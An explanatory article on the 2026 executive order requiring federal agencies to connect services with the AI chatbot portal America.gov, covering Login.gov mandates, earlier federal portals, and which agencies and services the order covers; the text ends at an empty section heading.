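# The executive order requiring federal agencies to integrate their services with America.gov

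## America.gov, the order and the federal portals that came before

On 29 September 2026 President Donald Trump launched America.gov, a website where an AI chatbot answers questions about United States government services. At the launch event in the Andrew W. Mellon Auditorium in Washington, he signed Executive Order 14432, "Streamlining Access to Government Services Through America.gov", as FedScoop reported in *Trump launches AI-fueled America.gov in bid to tie government services together* (2026). The order requires federal agencies to connect to the site, with some exceptions, any online service that has more than 100,000 users a year. It also makes Login.gov, the government's existing shared sign-in service, the way to sign in.

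The General Services Administration (GSA), which runs shared services for the rest of the government, operates America.gov. The National Design Studio, a temporary White House design team, built the site, which uses Google's Gemini and Elon Musk's Grok to generate answers.

### The site at launch and the plans for 2027

The homepage opened with a search box and sample questions about booking a campsite in a national park, replacing a Social Security card and changing one's name after a wedding. Kniep (2026), in *America.gov Is Live. Here's What It Can (and Can't) Do*, described a typical answer as a walkthrough of the steps, the documents to bring and where to go next, with links to the government pages it came from. By its own count, the site drew on about 29,000 government websites. Joe Gebbia, who heads the National Design Studio, said that changes to those websites would reach the chatbot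 immediately. Users did not need an account, and they could also speak a question aloud or upload a letter from the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) as a PDF and ask for an explanation in plain English.

In *Everything to know about America.gov, Trump's new AI website*, Scribner (2026) tried one of the site's suggested questions, about investing in a child's future. The chatbot replied that it could not give investment, tax or legal advice, then listed some methods that families typically use. Its larger limitation was that it could only answer questions. Users who wanted to file a form mostly got directions to the agency's own website.

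That is supposed to change in early 2027, when, according to the site, people will be able to complete forms, applications and renewals there. Preview videos showed how this might work. In the Medicare video, the applicant allows the site to fetch records from the Social Security Administration, the Department of Veterans Affairs and Medicare, checks them, answers a few yes-or-no questions and submits the application. In the passport video, the applicant confirms some personal details, adds a photo and pays online (the demonstration showed a sample fee of $165 and a wait of two to four weeks). A third video matched a résumé with federal job openings. At the launch, Gebbia also gave the example of a newlywed who wants to change their name. On day one, the chatbot explained where to go. In the planned version, Kniep writes, the newlywed would upload the marriage certificate once, and it would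 reach every agency that needs it.

Passports have a separate timetable. Secretary of State Marco Rubio said first-time applicants would soon be able to apply entirely online, possibly as early as this winter, and the State Department wants most Americans to apply through America.gov by the end of 2027. A person will still review each application.

The chatbot version of America.gov answers from public web pages and requires little from agencies beyond those pages. But to take a Medicare application, the site has to exchange data with other agencies' systems, under laws those agencies are accountable for following. A design team in the White House can't arrange that by itself, which is presumably why the launch came with an order.

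### What an executive order can do, and who carries it out

An executive order is a written instruction from the president to executive branch officials. Ballotpedia's *Improving Our Nation Through Better Design*, a page about an earlier Trump order, explains that such orders have a number, appear in the Federal Register (the government's official journal) and cite the president's authority for issuing them. The Federal Register printed the America.gov order on 2 October 2026.

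The president's authority must come from the Constitution or a statute. In 1952 the Supreme Court struck down President Truman's order to seize the country's steel mills because neither authorized it. A president can use an executive order to tell agencies how to use the powers and money they already have, and to set their priorities and deadlines. He can't use one to appropriate new money, repeal an act of Congress or excuse an agency from obeying one. The next president can revoke the order by signing another.

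Agencies integrating their services with America.gov must comply with existing law and policy, according to *Trump Administration Executive Order & Presidential Actions Hub*, a running summary by the law firm Greenberg Traurig. These requirements include the Privacy Act of 1974, which governs federal records about individuals; a provision in the part of the US Code on homeland security; and an August 2026 memorandum about Login.gov.

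That memorandum came from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that prepares the president's budget, reviews agencies' spending requests and issues binding management instructions to agencies. The order gives OMB 90 days, until 28 December 2026, to tell agencies how to connect their services to America.gov.

GSA manages federal buildings, buys goods and services for other agencies, and runs technology that they share, including Login.gov. It has no say over who gets a passport or a pension. Those decisions stay with the agencies to which Congress gave them, whichever website people use to apply.

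The Login.gov memorandum is a fair example of how OMB, the agencies and GSA divide the work. OMB set the rule and the dates. The agencies' chief information officers had to list every public website where people sign in, and GSA had to consult the agencies and write up best practices, as FedScoop reported.

### Authentication and identity proofing

A website that handles applications as well as questions needs two separate checks on its users. *Authentication* checks that the person signing in owns the account, and *identity proofing* checks that the owner is who they claim to be. Federal agencies follow technical guidelines on both from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Login.gov*.

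Suppose Ruth wants to claim a benefit online. She creates a Login.gov account with an email address, a password and a second factor, such as a text message to her phone. Signing in with the password and second factor is called authentication, and it is good evidence that she is the person who opened the account. It does not show that this person is Ruth, since a stranger could have opened an account in her name with his own phone. An agency will want more evidence before it pays out money, so Ruth also goes through identity proofing, in which she verifies her identity, remotely or in person, with evidence such as her state-issued ID. The *Login.gov Press Kit* points out that a thief with a stolen ID would still need the victim's phone or physical mailing address to claim a benefit.

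Ruth can then use the same account at other agencies, which is the appeal of a shared service and the reason Login.gov has such a large part in the order. GSA launched Login.gov in 2017. More than 40 federal and state agencies have since adopted it and over 100 million users have signed up, according to GSA figures cited by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress.

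### FirstGov, USA.gov and the E-Government Act

The government has been trying to build a single entrance to its online services for more than a quarter of a century. (The wish to help people who don't know which office to contact is older still: USAGov, the GSA program behind the website USA.gov, traces its own history to telephone information centers in the 1960s and to consumer booklets mailed from Pueblo, Colorado.)

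In December 1999 President Bill Clinton sent agencies a memorandum on electronic government. He told GSA to promote access to information organized by the type of service people wanted instead of by agency, and he told agencies to put the forms for the 500 most used government services online within a year, as far as possible. That same year the internet entrepreneur Eric Brewer offered to donate a search engine, which sped up work on a portal GSA had already begun. The portal opened in 2000 as FirstGov.gov. GSA and 22 other agencies paid for it in 2001 and 2002, and Congress has given it an annual appropriation since then.

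FirstGov made it much easier to find the right federal web page, but the agency that owned the page decided what people could do there. In 2000, an online form was often a document to print and mail, and there was no single sign-in that worked across agencies.

Congress put the portal into law with the E-Government Act of 2002. Section 204 requires OMB to work with GSA and other agencies to maintain an integrated online system through which the public can reach government information and services. Under its criteria, services should be organized by function or topic rather than by agency, with a continuing effort to make everything relevant to a given activity available from a single point. The White House promised something similar in September 2026. But Congress qualified the 2002 criteria with "to the extent practicable" and set no date for agencies to bring their own applications onto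 the portal, so an agency could comply by maintaining its website and letting FirstGov link to it.

In January 2007 FirstGov was renamed USA.gov, which put no new duties on anyone. The 2008 *Site Index* of USA.gov lists an A-to-Z directory of departments and agencies, pages by topic, gateways for groups such as veterans and small businesses, and a page of online services that let people do business "rather than waiting in line". The portal was a good directory, but people still did that business on the agencies' sites.

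### The 21st Century IDEA Act and the 2021 order

The next law, the 21st Century Integrated Digital Experience Act (21st Century IDEA Act), set standards for those sites. Trump signed it in December 2018. It requires agencies to make new and redesigned public websites accessible to people with disabilities, secure, searchable, consistent in appearance and usable on a phone. It also gave agencies two years to offer digital versions of the paper forms the public uses, and required them to plan for wider use of electronic signatures. Agencies had to keep other options for people who can't use digital services. Kniep reports that the America.gov order similarly keeps phone, mail and walk-in service.

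These requirements applied to each agency separately, so the Social Security and veterans' websites could both comply fully and still be separate sites with their own forms. Implementation was also slow. OMB did not issue its detailed guidance on the Act until September 2023, nearly five years after it was signed.

President Joe Biden's attempt came closer to the plan for America.gov. In December 2021 he signed an order on "customer experience", the government's term for how people fare when they deal with it. The White House's *Putting the Public First* (2021), a fact sheet for the signing, described "a tangled web of Government websites, offices, and phone numbers". The White House's *Executive Order on Transforming Federal Customer Experience and Service Delivery* (2021) lists several earlier efforts, including a 2011 order requiring every agency to write a customer service plan and a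 2015 order telling agencies to use behavioral science to help people access programs and benefits.

Biden's order was more specific. It set out 36 improvements across 17 agencies, according to GOBankingRates' *Claiming Social Security, SNAP and Medicare Is Now Easier*, including a redesign of USA.gov as a "Digital Federal Front Door". Others resembled the demonstrations of 2026, such as making it simpler to change an address with the government or a name with the Social Security Administration, both mentioned in PBS's *Biden aims to cut bureaucratic runaround for government services*. The order also directed the State Department to let people renew passports online, and the department opened that service to the general public on its own website in September 2024.

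That last case shows fairly well why the front door did not replace the agency sites. Biden's order made each agency responsible for improving its own services, so any improvements appeared on that agency's website. GSA was to improve USA.gov so that people could use it to find services elsewhere. *Introducing the new USA.gov* (2023), USAGov's announcement of the new site, still described completing a service that involved several agencies as something to "explore and eventually establish" through partnerships. USAGov could not require agencies to join these partnerships.

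The consequences for the public were still visible at the end of 2025. The *Login.gov Program Roadmap* (2025) listed complaints about having too many accounts and passwords and having to enter the same information repeatedly. It traced them to fragmentation between levels of government and between the programs and bureaus within each. The 2026 order describes America.gov as "the unified digital front door to the Federal Government", a phrase quoted in Bureaucracy Times' *America.gov Is Anonymous Until It Isn't* (2026). That description is less novel than the order's requirement that agencies connect their services to one common site, at least for services above its threshold. None of the earlier efforts had obliged agencies to do so.

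### USA.gov beside America.gov

The federal government already had a portal, USAGov, before it launched America.gov. On 30 August 2026, a month before the launch, the government's performance website still carried GSA's *Public Experience Portfolio*. The *Portfolio* calls USAGov the "federal front door" and says it connects people with government information more than 113 million times a year. That number includes phone calls, emails, web chats and social media as well as website visits. USAGov also offers a tool that helps people work out which benefits they might qualify for, beginning with bereavement, retirement and disability, and then refers them to the right agency. The tool overlaps heavily with what the America.gov chatbot did on its first day.

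Neither FedScoop nor Scribner reported any plan to close USA.gov when America.gov opened. USAGov says section 204 of the E-Government Act mandates USA.gov, and only Congress can repeal that section, so the order could not abolish the portal's legal basis. But section 204 gives USA.gov itself limited protection because it requires an integrated online system without naming a web address. GSA renamed the portal in 2007 without a new statute, and it could plausibly argue that America.gov now satisfies section 204.

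## From the National Design Studio to the Login.gov mandate, August 2025 to September 2026

On 21 August 2025, Trump issued Executive Order 14338, "Improving Our Nation Through Better Design", which created the team that built America.gov. The site opened thirteen months later. The order covered the look and usability of federal websites and offices, which each agency would continue to run itself. It did not mention AI or a common portal. On 31 August 2026, OMB memorandum M-26-18 set the rule on signing in.

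### Executive Order 14338

In the 2025 order, Trump complained that the government had "lagged behind in usability and aesthetics". This was expensive, because old systems cost a lot to maintain, and it wasted the public's time. He started an initiative called America by Design and set up a National Design Studio inside the White House to help carry it out. An administrator who reports to the chief of staff's office leads the Studio, and a Chief Design Officer recruits designers and advises agencies.

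The order also placed within the Studio a temporary organization that expires after three years, on 21 August 2028. Its expiry does not affect any other authority under the order, so the Studio and the Chief Design Officer's post could presumably outlast it.

Joe Gebbia, the billionaire co-founder of Airbnb, became Chief Design Officer. He had joined the administration in early 2025 to modernize the federal retirement system, which still keeps paper records in limestone mines in Pennsylvania. According to Government Executive's *New White House design team aims for ‘delightful’ websites* (2026), he expected to stay six months, but agency heads began asking him to redesign their websites, and he pitched a design initiative to Trump. It was still unclear in February 2026 who held the separate post of administrator, and the White House did not answer when asked.

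The Studio's formal powers were modest. Gebbia could advise an agency to change its website, but the agency made the decision. Agency heads had to consult him, give priority to the websites and physical sites that matter most in people's everyday lives, and "produce initial results by July 4, 2026", the 250th anniversary of independence. The order did not define "initial results" or require anyone to publish them. Agency heads also had to consult Gebbia on complying with the 21st Century IDEA Act, which already bound them. GSA had to work with him on updating the U.S. Web Design System, a shared kit of code and guidance for federal websites.

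### The figures behind the order

The White House reported in its *Fact Sheet* for the signing that there were about 26,000 federal websites, of which only 6% rated "good" for mobile performance, 45% were not mobile friendly, and less than 20% used code from the design system. It gave no source for these figures.

Two of the figures were about two years old. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2023) on the Biden administration's web guidance, published in September 2023, reported the 45% figure and that 80% of sites did not use the design system's code. A month later the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank, cited similar numbers from the Federal IT Dashboard, a GSA website. The 2025 sentence about the design code, including the phrase "inconsistent and varying user experiences", matches one in ITIF's *Most Federal Websites Are Still Bad, But That Can Change*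 (2023) almost word for word.

The dashboard's mobile measurements came from a Google test that was retired on 1 December 2023, according to the Federal IT Dashboard's *Federal Website Metrics*, so nobody could have used it to recheck the 45% figure in 2025. The origin of the 6% figure is unclear. It does not appear in either of the 2023 publications or in the newer measurements that OMB released in January 2025.

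Those newer measurements, in *The Federal Government's Web Presence*, would have been a better basis for the order. OMB found that 25% of public-facing sites met its standard for consistent design, and 41% met all of its measures of mobile-friendliness. OMB's mobile test differed from Google's, so the results don't show whether mobile performance had risen or fallen. Of 6,805 sites, 3,562 had improved on at least one measure in a year. The scans covered only homepages, so they are limited evidence about the services behind those pages.

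OMB also found that, among sites that shared their traffic data, the 50 most visited accounted for nearly 80% of page views, and 61% of those 50 met the standard for consistent design. Counting every site equally therefore makes the typical visit look worse than it was. Federal websites had serious problems (only 29% of all sites passed OMB's accessibility checks), but the White House's figures left out a year of progress.

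### The closure of 18F

The order sought to recruit designers a few months after the administration had got rid of many. 18F, a digital consulting office inside GSA, and the U.S. Digital Service had built the design system. GSA closed 18F in March 2025, and the Digital Service became the U.S. DOGE Service, which housed the Department of Government Efficiency, Elon Musk's cost-cutting project. Government Executive's *Trump signs order calling for improved government design* (2025) pointed out the contradiction when the order appeared.

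Ashleigh Axios, a creative director in the Obama White House, put it more sharply to Government Executive, saying, "When you torch a landscape, you can stand in the middle of it". Matt Lira, who worked on innovation in the first Trump administration, replied that the cuts had not been Gebbia's decision, and that Gebbia had studied earlier attempts to modernize the retirement system and met the career officials involved. Lira also thought a team with White House backing could get agencies to follow standards they had neglected for years. Both could be right, since the Studio had more political weight than 18F, but the government had lost many of the people who knew how its websites worked.

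That knowledge matters because federal websites are built and run separately. Mikey Dickerson, the first head of the U.S. Digital Service, told Government Executive that each site has its own technology, its own contractor and a single person who has the password. Gebbia counted roughly 27,000 sites and wanted to fix them all, and the Studio was experimenting with AI to redesign whole websites.

The U.S. Web Design System became a source of conflict. On the morning of the America.gov launch, FedScoop's *Websites ‘in jeopardy’ amid U.S. Web Design System takeover, coalition tells GSA* (2026) reported a letter to GSA from a coalition of dozens of software developers. Administration officials had changed the system's leadership, introduced new AI tools and shut out members of its open-source community.

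### What agencies had delivered by 4 July 2026

By February 2026 the Studio had launched just over ten websites, mostly for White House priorities. They included TrumpRx, which lists discounted cash prices for prescription drugs, and a nutrition site, realfood.gov. The Studio's own selection of its work also includes sites for Trump Accounts, the Genesis Mission (an AI research initiative) and two recruitment programs. Its retirement site is the clearest case of improving an existing service. Federal employees can now apply for retirement online, although the government had been working towards that for years before the Studio was created.

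Several of the new sites launched with accessibility problems, some of which the team later fixed. Ethan Marcotte, formerly of 18F, noted that the sites' large size could also make them hard to load for people with limited data or no broadband.

It is harder to establish what the agencies themselves had achieved. AltNDS's *Tracking the National Design Studio*, an independent site critical of the Studio, recorded that the July deadline passed with no public accounting of results. AltNDS calls it a reporting deadline, but agencies had to produce results and did not have to publish a report. They may have made changes without announcing them, so outsiders can't tell whether the order changed much beyond the sites the Studio built.

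By then the Studio had moved on to larger projects. Gregory Barbaccia, the federal chief information officer, had said by February that he was working with the Studio on a single "digital front door", so that people would not have to give the same information to different agencies. AltNDS traced a preview of the voter registration site vote.gov, and a new passports.gov, to the White House. The Election Assistance Commission, which runs vote.gov, said the Studio's work on that site had been paused.

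In July 2026 GSA asked the Studio to help redesign Login.gov. Konkel (2026) reported in *GSA taps White House design team to revamp Login.gov* that GSA would still decide which changes to adopt. The 2025 order set up a similar arrangement, in which the Studio designs and the responsible agency decides. However, OMB soon took one important decision about sign-in away from the agencies.

### M-26-18: which websites must offer Login.gov

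OMB director Russell Vought signed M-26-18, *Scaling Use of Login.gov to Deliver a Universal Sign-on for Public Services*, on 31 August (Vought, 2026). The memo requires agencies to offer Login.gov on public-facing websites where individuals sign in to use a service for themselves. "Universal" means that Login.gov must be available on all of these sites, but it does not have to be the only sign-in option.

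In a December 2015 cybersecurity law, Congress had already required agencies to adopt a single sign-on platform developed by GSA within one year. Many agencies kept using other systems after Login.gov opened. Vought cited that law (6 U.S.C. 1523) as the basis for the mandate, so M-26-18 mostly enforces an old requirement with new dates.

| Date | Who must act | Task |
|---|---|---|
| 30 October 2026 | Agencies | List all public-facing websites where people sign in |
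| 29 November 2026 | GSA | Begin regular meetings with agencies that use Login.gov |
| 29 December 2026 | National Institute of Standards and Technology | Publish help for agencies on assessing identity risks |
| 27 February 2027 | GSA | Publish a best-practice guide and hold an industry day |
| 28 April 2027 | Agencies | Assess the identity risks of each service with a sign-in or identity check |
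| 31 August 2027 | Agencies | Put Login.gov on existing covered websites for "high impact" services |
| End of February 2028 | Agencies | Report how many people use each sign-in option on those websites, and how well it performs |
| 31 August 2028 | Agencies | Put Login.gov on all other existing covered websites |

High impact services come from providers that OMB has designated, generally because they serve many people or meet especially important needs. The last deadline falls ten days after the Studio's temporary organization expires.

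The mandate leaves out websites used only by organizations, such as businesses and state governments, or only by people acting for somebody else. If a website serves both a taxpayer and the taxpayer's accountant, the agency must offer Login.gov to the taxpayer but can choose whether to offer it to the accountant. Agencies can also choose whether to offer it in mobile apps. The 2015 law exempts the Department of War (formerly the Department of Defense), the intelligence agencies and national security systems, though Vought encouraged the department to offer Login.gov where practicable.

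An agency that can't meet a deadline for offering Login.gov must explain to OMB which operational requirements prevent it. The agency head must personally certify this, and the notice also goes to committees of Congress. This requirement is probably a stronger incentive than the deadline, because signing such a notice is uncomfortable for an agency head.

The rule for identity proofing is looser. Agencies that need to verify someone's identity must use Login.gov unless they determine that it doesn't suit the users, risks or operations of a particular service. They can make that determination themselves, without a personal certification to Congress. An agency could therefore let a user sign in with Login.gov but send them to another company to verify their identity.

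### Why commercial providers remain allowed

The private companies ID.me and CLEAR also verify identities for federal agencies. On Medicare.gov, for example, users can choose between Login.gov and commercial options, according to Nextgov's *White House mandates agencies use Login.gov for public-facing websites*.

Vought allowed agencies to keep such alternatives for two reasons. First, Login.gov can't serve everyone equally well, because young people and Americans living abroad may have few official records to verify their identity. Second, millions of people already have accounts with other providers, and closing them would create the sort of nuisance the policy aims to remove. Agencies must phase out any alternative that neither reason justifies, and they must promote Login.gov as the default for new accounts wherever it can serve the user.

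The exception for existing users is broad, because a provider can stay on the strength of having many accounts already. Vought told agencies to review the need regularly, including by counting active users, but set no date by which commercial sign-ins must end. In October, Senators Ron Wyden and Elizabeth Warren objected to the Treasury and the IRS using ID.me, as reported in FedScoop's *Treasury, IRS use of third-party ID verification under fire* (2026). The Treasury's chief information officer, Sam Corcos, had also recently become acting head of Login.gov, according to FedScoop's *OMB issues anticipated memo enforcing Login-dot-gov use*.

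The administration's case for Login.gov was partly financial. Agencies often pay to verify a person whom another agency has already verified, and they pay companies to check details against records the government holds. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) added that people should never have to leave the .gov domain to deal with the government. Vought also wanted agencies, with the user's consent, to fill in forms with information the user had already given through Login.gov. America.gov's planned application service depends on the same idea.

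Commercial companies would still do much of the identity checking under the mandate, which changes who manages Ruth's account more than who checks her documents. When Ruth uploads pictures of her driver's license, Login.gov sends the data to LexisNexis, which looks for signs of tampering and checks that the details belong to one person. A service run by the association of state motor vehicle administrators then checks the license data. LexisNexis also checks that her phone number is hers. If she can't upload the license, she can take it to a participating post office.

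### Login.gov's size and audit record

Login.gov served more than 50 federal and state agencies by December 2025, according to its *Program Roadmap* (2025). AltNDS reports more than 150 million accounts, though the number of people may well be lower, since one person can open several. In 2021 GSA allocated about $187 million to the service from a federal fund for modernizing technology, partly to improve security and fraud controls.

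The most damaging audit came in March 2023, when GSA's inspector general found that officials had told other agencies that Login.gov met "identity assurance level 2" when it did not. This federal standard requires evidence that a claimed identity exists and belongs to the applicant. At the time, that meant comparing the applicant with their ID, in person or through a biometric check such as a selfie. Login.gov did neither. GSA had nonetheless billed agencies more than $10 million, according to Biometric Update's *US GSA gets caught fibbing about Login.gov identity verification compliance*. Agencies that relied on GSA's assurance would have overestimated how well their benefits were protected.

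Login.gov has since closed that gap. It first offered a compliant service in October 2024 and made remote proofing at this level available to all users in March 2025, according to *Identity Verification*, GAO testimony to a House subcommittee (Cruz Cain, 2026).

But compliance did not stop fraud. In May 2025, GSA disclosed in a contract document that suspected fraudulent accounts had passed the new checks. Login.gov's anti-fraud team investigated the accounts and found signs of fraud in all of them. The team expected such attempts to become much more sophisticated and concluded that the platform needed another layer of verification. This is more worrying for the 2026 mandate than the 2023 scandal, because it concerns a weakness in the system agencies now have to use.

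In June 2025, GAO found that Login.gov followed four of five recommended data protection practices but did not fully test its backups, so a breach or equipment failure could have caused permanent data loss. GSA then began testing the backups annually, which GAO confirmed in July 2026.

Other agencies also had complaints. Of the 21 that GAO covered in 2024, nine reported technical problems such as high failure rates, too little fraud control or no way to see who was signing in, and eight objected to the pricing. GAO recommended that GSA agree with these agencies on fixes and on dates for making them. GSA published a roadmap and set up an advisory group, but by July 2026 it had still not agreed on the dates, and this was GAO's only recommendation still open. M-26-18 requires GSA to meet its agency customers at least every quarter, so they can raise complaints, but it doesn't require GSA to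 agree on a timetable with them.

Price was especially a problem for agencies with few users. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission verified only about 200 people a year, too few to justify Login.gov's charges, so it chose the credit bureau Experian, according to Biometric Update's *Login.gov stumbles in federal effort to modernize digital identity*, which cited the 2025 audit. GSA had said that new prices in July 2024 could cut the cost of identity proofing by up to 70%, yet many agencies still found commercial vendors cheaper. GSA introduced another, lower-cost pricing model in July 2026, after those audits. The White House expects savings from scale, which may make the service more attractive to small agencies, but the mandate applies to them either way.

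### The veterans' benefits order of 8 September 2026

Eight days after M-26-18 and three weeks before the America.gov launch, Trump signed an order covering people leaving the military, the Department of War and the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA). To decide on benefits for people leaving the military, the VA needs their service and medical records, which the Department of War holds. Trump blamed outdated systems and procedures for delays in health coverage, payments, education and job placement.

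The White House's *Accelerating Access to Veterans’ Benefits and Employment Opportunities* gave the departments 30 days, until 8 October, to ensure that personnel files, health records and treatment records reach Veterans Affairs immediately when someone is discharged. Within 180 days, by 7 March 2027, they must share these records continuously, from when a person enters the military until they no longer need veterans' benefits. By the same date, the departments must deploy AI tools that help veterans apply for benefits through a "comprehensive single source", including job training and openings from the Department of Labor.

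The departments must also review their existing contracts for the underlying software within 120 days, by 6 January 2027, and, as far as the law allows, add a requirement that the systems work with each other's records. Future contracts must include the same requirement. Otherwise, a department could be ordered to share a file that its supplier has no obligation to make readable elsewhere.

This instruction is much easier to carry out than a general call for agencies to work together, because the two departments know which records to send, when to send them and who should receive them. Trump also cited the laws they must follow, including the Privacy Act and specific statutes on veterans' records. A portal for the whole government needs similar decisions for each exchange of data, often among agencies that have never shared those records. The veterans' order mentions neither America.gov nor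 Login.gov, so its text leaves open whether the "single source" for veterans will be part of the new portal or a separate website.

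## Which agencies and services the order covers

According to Bureaucracy Times, a blog that follows the Federal Register, the America.gov order defines "covered services" as those with more than 100,000 users a year, except IRS tax filing and the services of the Department of War and the intelligence community. FedScoop quotes the order as directing officials to make America.gov "the single point of entry for Americans to access covered services online".

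The order is narrower than some of the publicity suggested. A launch-day post on X, reproduced by Kniep, said that "every" federal agency was to integrate with the site immediately. *White House launches AI-powered ‘America.gov’ digital front door* (Robles, 2026) reported more accurately that agencies must integrate "many of their services".

Kniep and Bureaucracy Times agree on the threshold but describe the exceptions differently. Neither gives the order's definition of an agency or says who counts the users. Readers can therefore only infer whether the order covers certain services, at least until OMB issues its implementation memo.

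### Which bodies are agencies

M-26-18, the Login.gov memo, is the best guide to what the order means by "agency," because section 5(b)(iii) of the order requires agencies to carry out the memo. The memo uses the Paperwork Reduction Act's definition, at 44 U.S.C. 3502(1). It covers the cabinet departments, government corporations, other establishments in the executive branch and independent regulatory agencies. It excludes the Government Accountability Office, the Federal Election Commission, the governments of the District of Columbia and the territories, and government-owned laboratories run by contractors.

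Independent regulatory agencies include the Federal Trade Commission and the Securities and Exchange Commission. Congress designed them to be partly insulated from the president's control, and earlier presidents often left them out of management orders or only encouraged them to comply. Trump rejected that practice in February 2025 with an order putting them under White House supervision, except for the Federal Reserve's monetary policy. The America.gov order therefore probably covers them too. If it defines "agency" more narrowly than the memo does, they must offer Login.gov but need not connect their services to America.gov.

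The answer affects few services, but some are large. The Federal Trade Commission's National Do Not Call Registry, which holds more than 200 million phone numbers, and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's service for complaints about banks and lenders would both easily pass the threshold.

The Social Security Administration is independent in the sense that it sits outside the cabinet departments. It isn't a regulator, and the Paperwork Reduction Act does not list it as an independent regulatory agency, so an exemption for those agencies would not cover it.

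The order doesn't cover the courts or Congress, however it defines "agency", because the president can't give them management instructions. PACER, the federal courts' website for case records, and online copyright registration can both stay separate, the latter because the Copyright Office is part of the Library of Congress.

### What counts as a service, and who counts its users

One hundred thousand users, or about one US resident in 3,400, is a low threshold for a national service. It is harder to decide what counts as one service, because agencies can divide the same work in several ways. The Department of Veterans Affairs could treat VA.gov as one service with millions of users, or it could count disability claims, prescription refills and education benefits separately. Its main services would meet the threshold either way, but some smaller ones might not if counted separately.

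It is also unclear whether a website that only provides information counts as a service. Millions of people read National Weather Service forecasts online without applying for anything or signing in. Bureaucracy Times quotes the order's opening section as describing a site "through which an individual may sign in", which suggests its drafters mainly had applications and accounts in mind. In any case, the chatbot already draws on the information pages.

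In M-26-18, Vought also defined "public-facing" websites as those meant for members of the public rather than for federal employees or contractors acting on an agency's behalf. If OMB uses the same test for America.gov, an internal payroll system for personnel staff would not count as public-facing. The retirement site that Gebbia's team worked on probably would, because a federal employee applying for her own pension is acting for herself.

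That retirement service also illustrates a problem with an annual threshold. The government typically receives around 100,000 retirement applications a year, and more when many employees leave at once, so the service could meet the threshold one year and miss it the next. Applications for disaster aid vary even more because they depend on the weather. OMB could deal with this by averaging over several years, or by keeping a service on the list once it has met the threshold.

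The word "users" needs a definition too. Visits are easy to count, but one person may visit a website many times or hold several accounts. Agencies have the application records and sign-in data, so they will probably count users with a method set by OMB. The list of sign-in websites that M-26-18 required is a natural place to start, though it omits services that need no sign-in. Under M-26-18, agencies also don't have to report user numbers for most sites until well after the implementation memo is due, if at all.

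An agency that does the counting could keep a service off America.gov by splitting it into smaller ones that each fall below the 100,000 threshold. OMB can limit this by defining a single service in its memo, but only the president can change the threshold, by amending the order.

Neither Bureaucracy Times nor Kniep mentions individual waivers, though OMB might adopt something like the certification procedure in M-26-18. Adding a service should be simpler. An agency with a smaller service could presumably ask GSA to connect it, if the agency has the money and legal authority.

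### The exceptions for taxes, defense and intelligence

Neither account gives the administration's reasons for the exceptions, but the ones for the Department of War and the intelligence community match exemptions in the 2015 law behind Login.gov. The drafters may have carried those exemptions over, which would spare the department and the intelligence agencies from connecting to a site whose sign-in they are not required to share.

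Kniep describes the exception as covering "anything tied to national security", which would be considerably wider than the two bodies Bureaucracy Times names, the Department of War and the intelligence community. The difference matters for the Department of Homeland Security's Trusted Traveler Programs website, where people apply for Global Entry, the faster lane through US border control. The website has millions of members and already uses Login.gov. The order covers it if the exception is limited to those two bodies, but it might be exempt under Kniep's version.

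The intelligence community also includes offices inside ordinary departments, such as the State Department's intelligence bureau and the FBI's intelligence elements. The usual statutory definition covers those offices but not the rest of their departments, so the State Department's intelligence bureau is a weak reason to exempt passport services. The FBI's website for reporting internet crime, which received more than 800,000 complaints in 2024, is probably covered by the order for the same reason.

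The order exempts the Department of War's own online services for members of the military, including those for military health coverage, but it does not exempt Veterans Affairs. Service members will therefore move from exempt services to covered ones when they are discharged. The White House estimated in 2021 that about 200,000 service members return to civilian life each year, joining more than 18 million veterans. This move makes the separate veterans' order of 8 September more important, because that order binds both departments.

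The tax exception has no counterpart in M-26-18. One guess at the reason for the exception is that tax law imposes strict confidentiality on returns. Another is that most people file through commercial software or a paid preparer, and taking returns through America.gov would have reopened the question of whether the government should compete with the software companies. The administration had recently answered that question by closing Direct File, the IRS's free filing website, before the 2026 filing season.

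### Six services tested against the definition

Passport renewal is the clearest example of a covered service. The State Department is an executive department and already runs an online renewal service. In 2024, it estimated that about five million people a year would be able to use the service, which would meet the usage threshold even if only a small share of them did. None of the reported exceptions applies.

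A **replacement Social Security card** is almost as clear a case, although the published figure counts accounts, not card requests. The Social Security Administration recently reached 105 million online accounts, against a goal of 200 million for the year, according to Nextgov's *Digital Government*. If one account holder in a thousand asked for a new card online, that would be 105,000 people, just enough to meet the threshold. The real share is very likely higher, since people often lose their cards. If OMB treats the whole online account as one service, the number of card requests doesn't matter.

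Whether the order covers a **campsite booking** depends more on what OMB counts as a service. Most federal campsites that take reservations are on Recreation.gov, which several agencies share and which lists more than 100,000 individual sites. The website as a whole must have far more than 100,000 users, but a single campground would almost never have that many, so counting by campground would exempt nearly all of them and make little sense. The question is also complicated because the Army Corps of Engineers, part of the Department of War, offers many of the campsites, while the Forest Service, part of the Department of Agriculture, manages the Recreation.gov contract. The sensible reading is that the order covers the whole website, including the Corps's campsites.

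The two accounts of the order differ on whether it covers looking up the status of a tax refund. Filing a return is exempt under both, but the refund lookup is a separate service in which the taxpayer files nothing. Bureaucracy Times limits the exception to "IRS tax filing", which would leave the lookup covered, whereas Kniep writes that "taxes are exempt", which would exclude it. Bureaucracy Times is probably closer to the text, since it cites the order section by section and Kniep was summarizing it for general readers.

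Besides refunds, the answer affects the IRS's individual online account, one of the government's larger online accounts. The IRS must connect it to America.gov on the narrow reading but not on the broad one. Nearly 38 million taxpayers now use the account to make payments, read notices and get transcripts, a rise of 34% in a year, Newsroom America reported on 2 December 2026.

A permit with 40,000 users a year falls below the threshold, so the agency has no duty to connect it. The agency may still have to offer Login.gov if individuals use the permit, because M-26-18 has no minimum number of users. Coverage might also depend on which website the agency uses. If it issues a permit for a popular hike on its own website, the count is 40,000. If it issues the permit through Recreation.gov, and OMB counts that website as one service, the permit is covered along with the campsites.

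**Food assistance** has far more than 100,000 users, but the order probably changes little about how they apply. The Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP), formerly food stamps, helps about 40 million people a month. The Department of Agriculture pays for the benefits and writes the rules, but people apply to a state agency (in some states, through their county), which decides whether they qualify. America.gov can explain SNAP and link to the right state's online application, as the chatbot did from its first day. But an executive order to federal agencies doesn't bind states, so they don't have to accept applications through the site.

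### State programs and offline services

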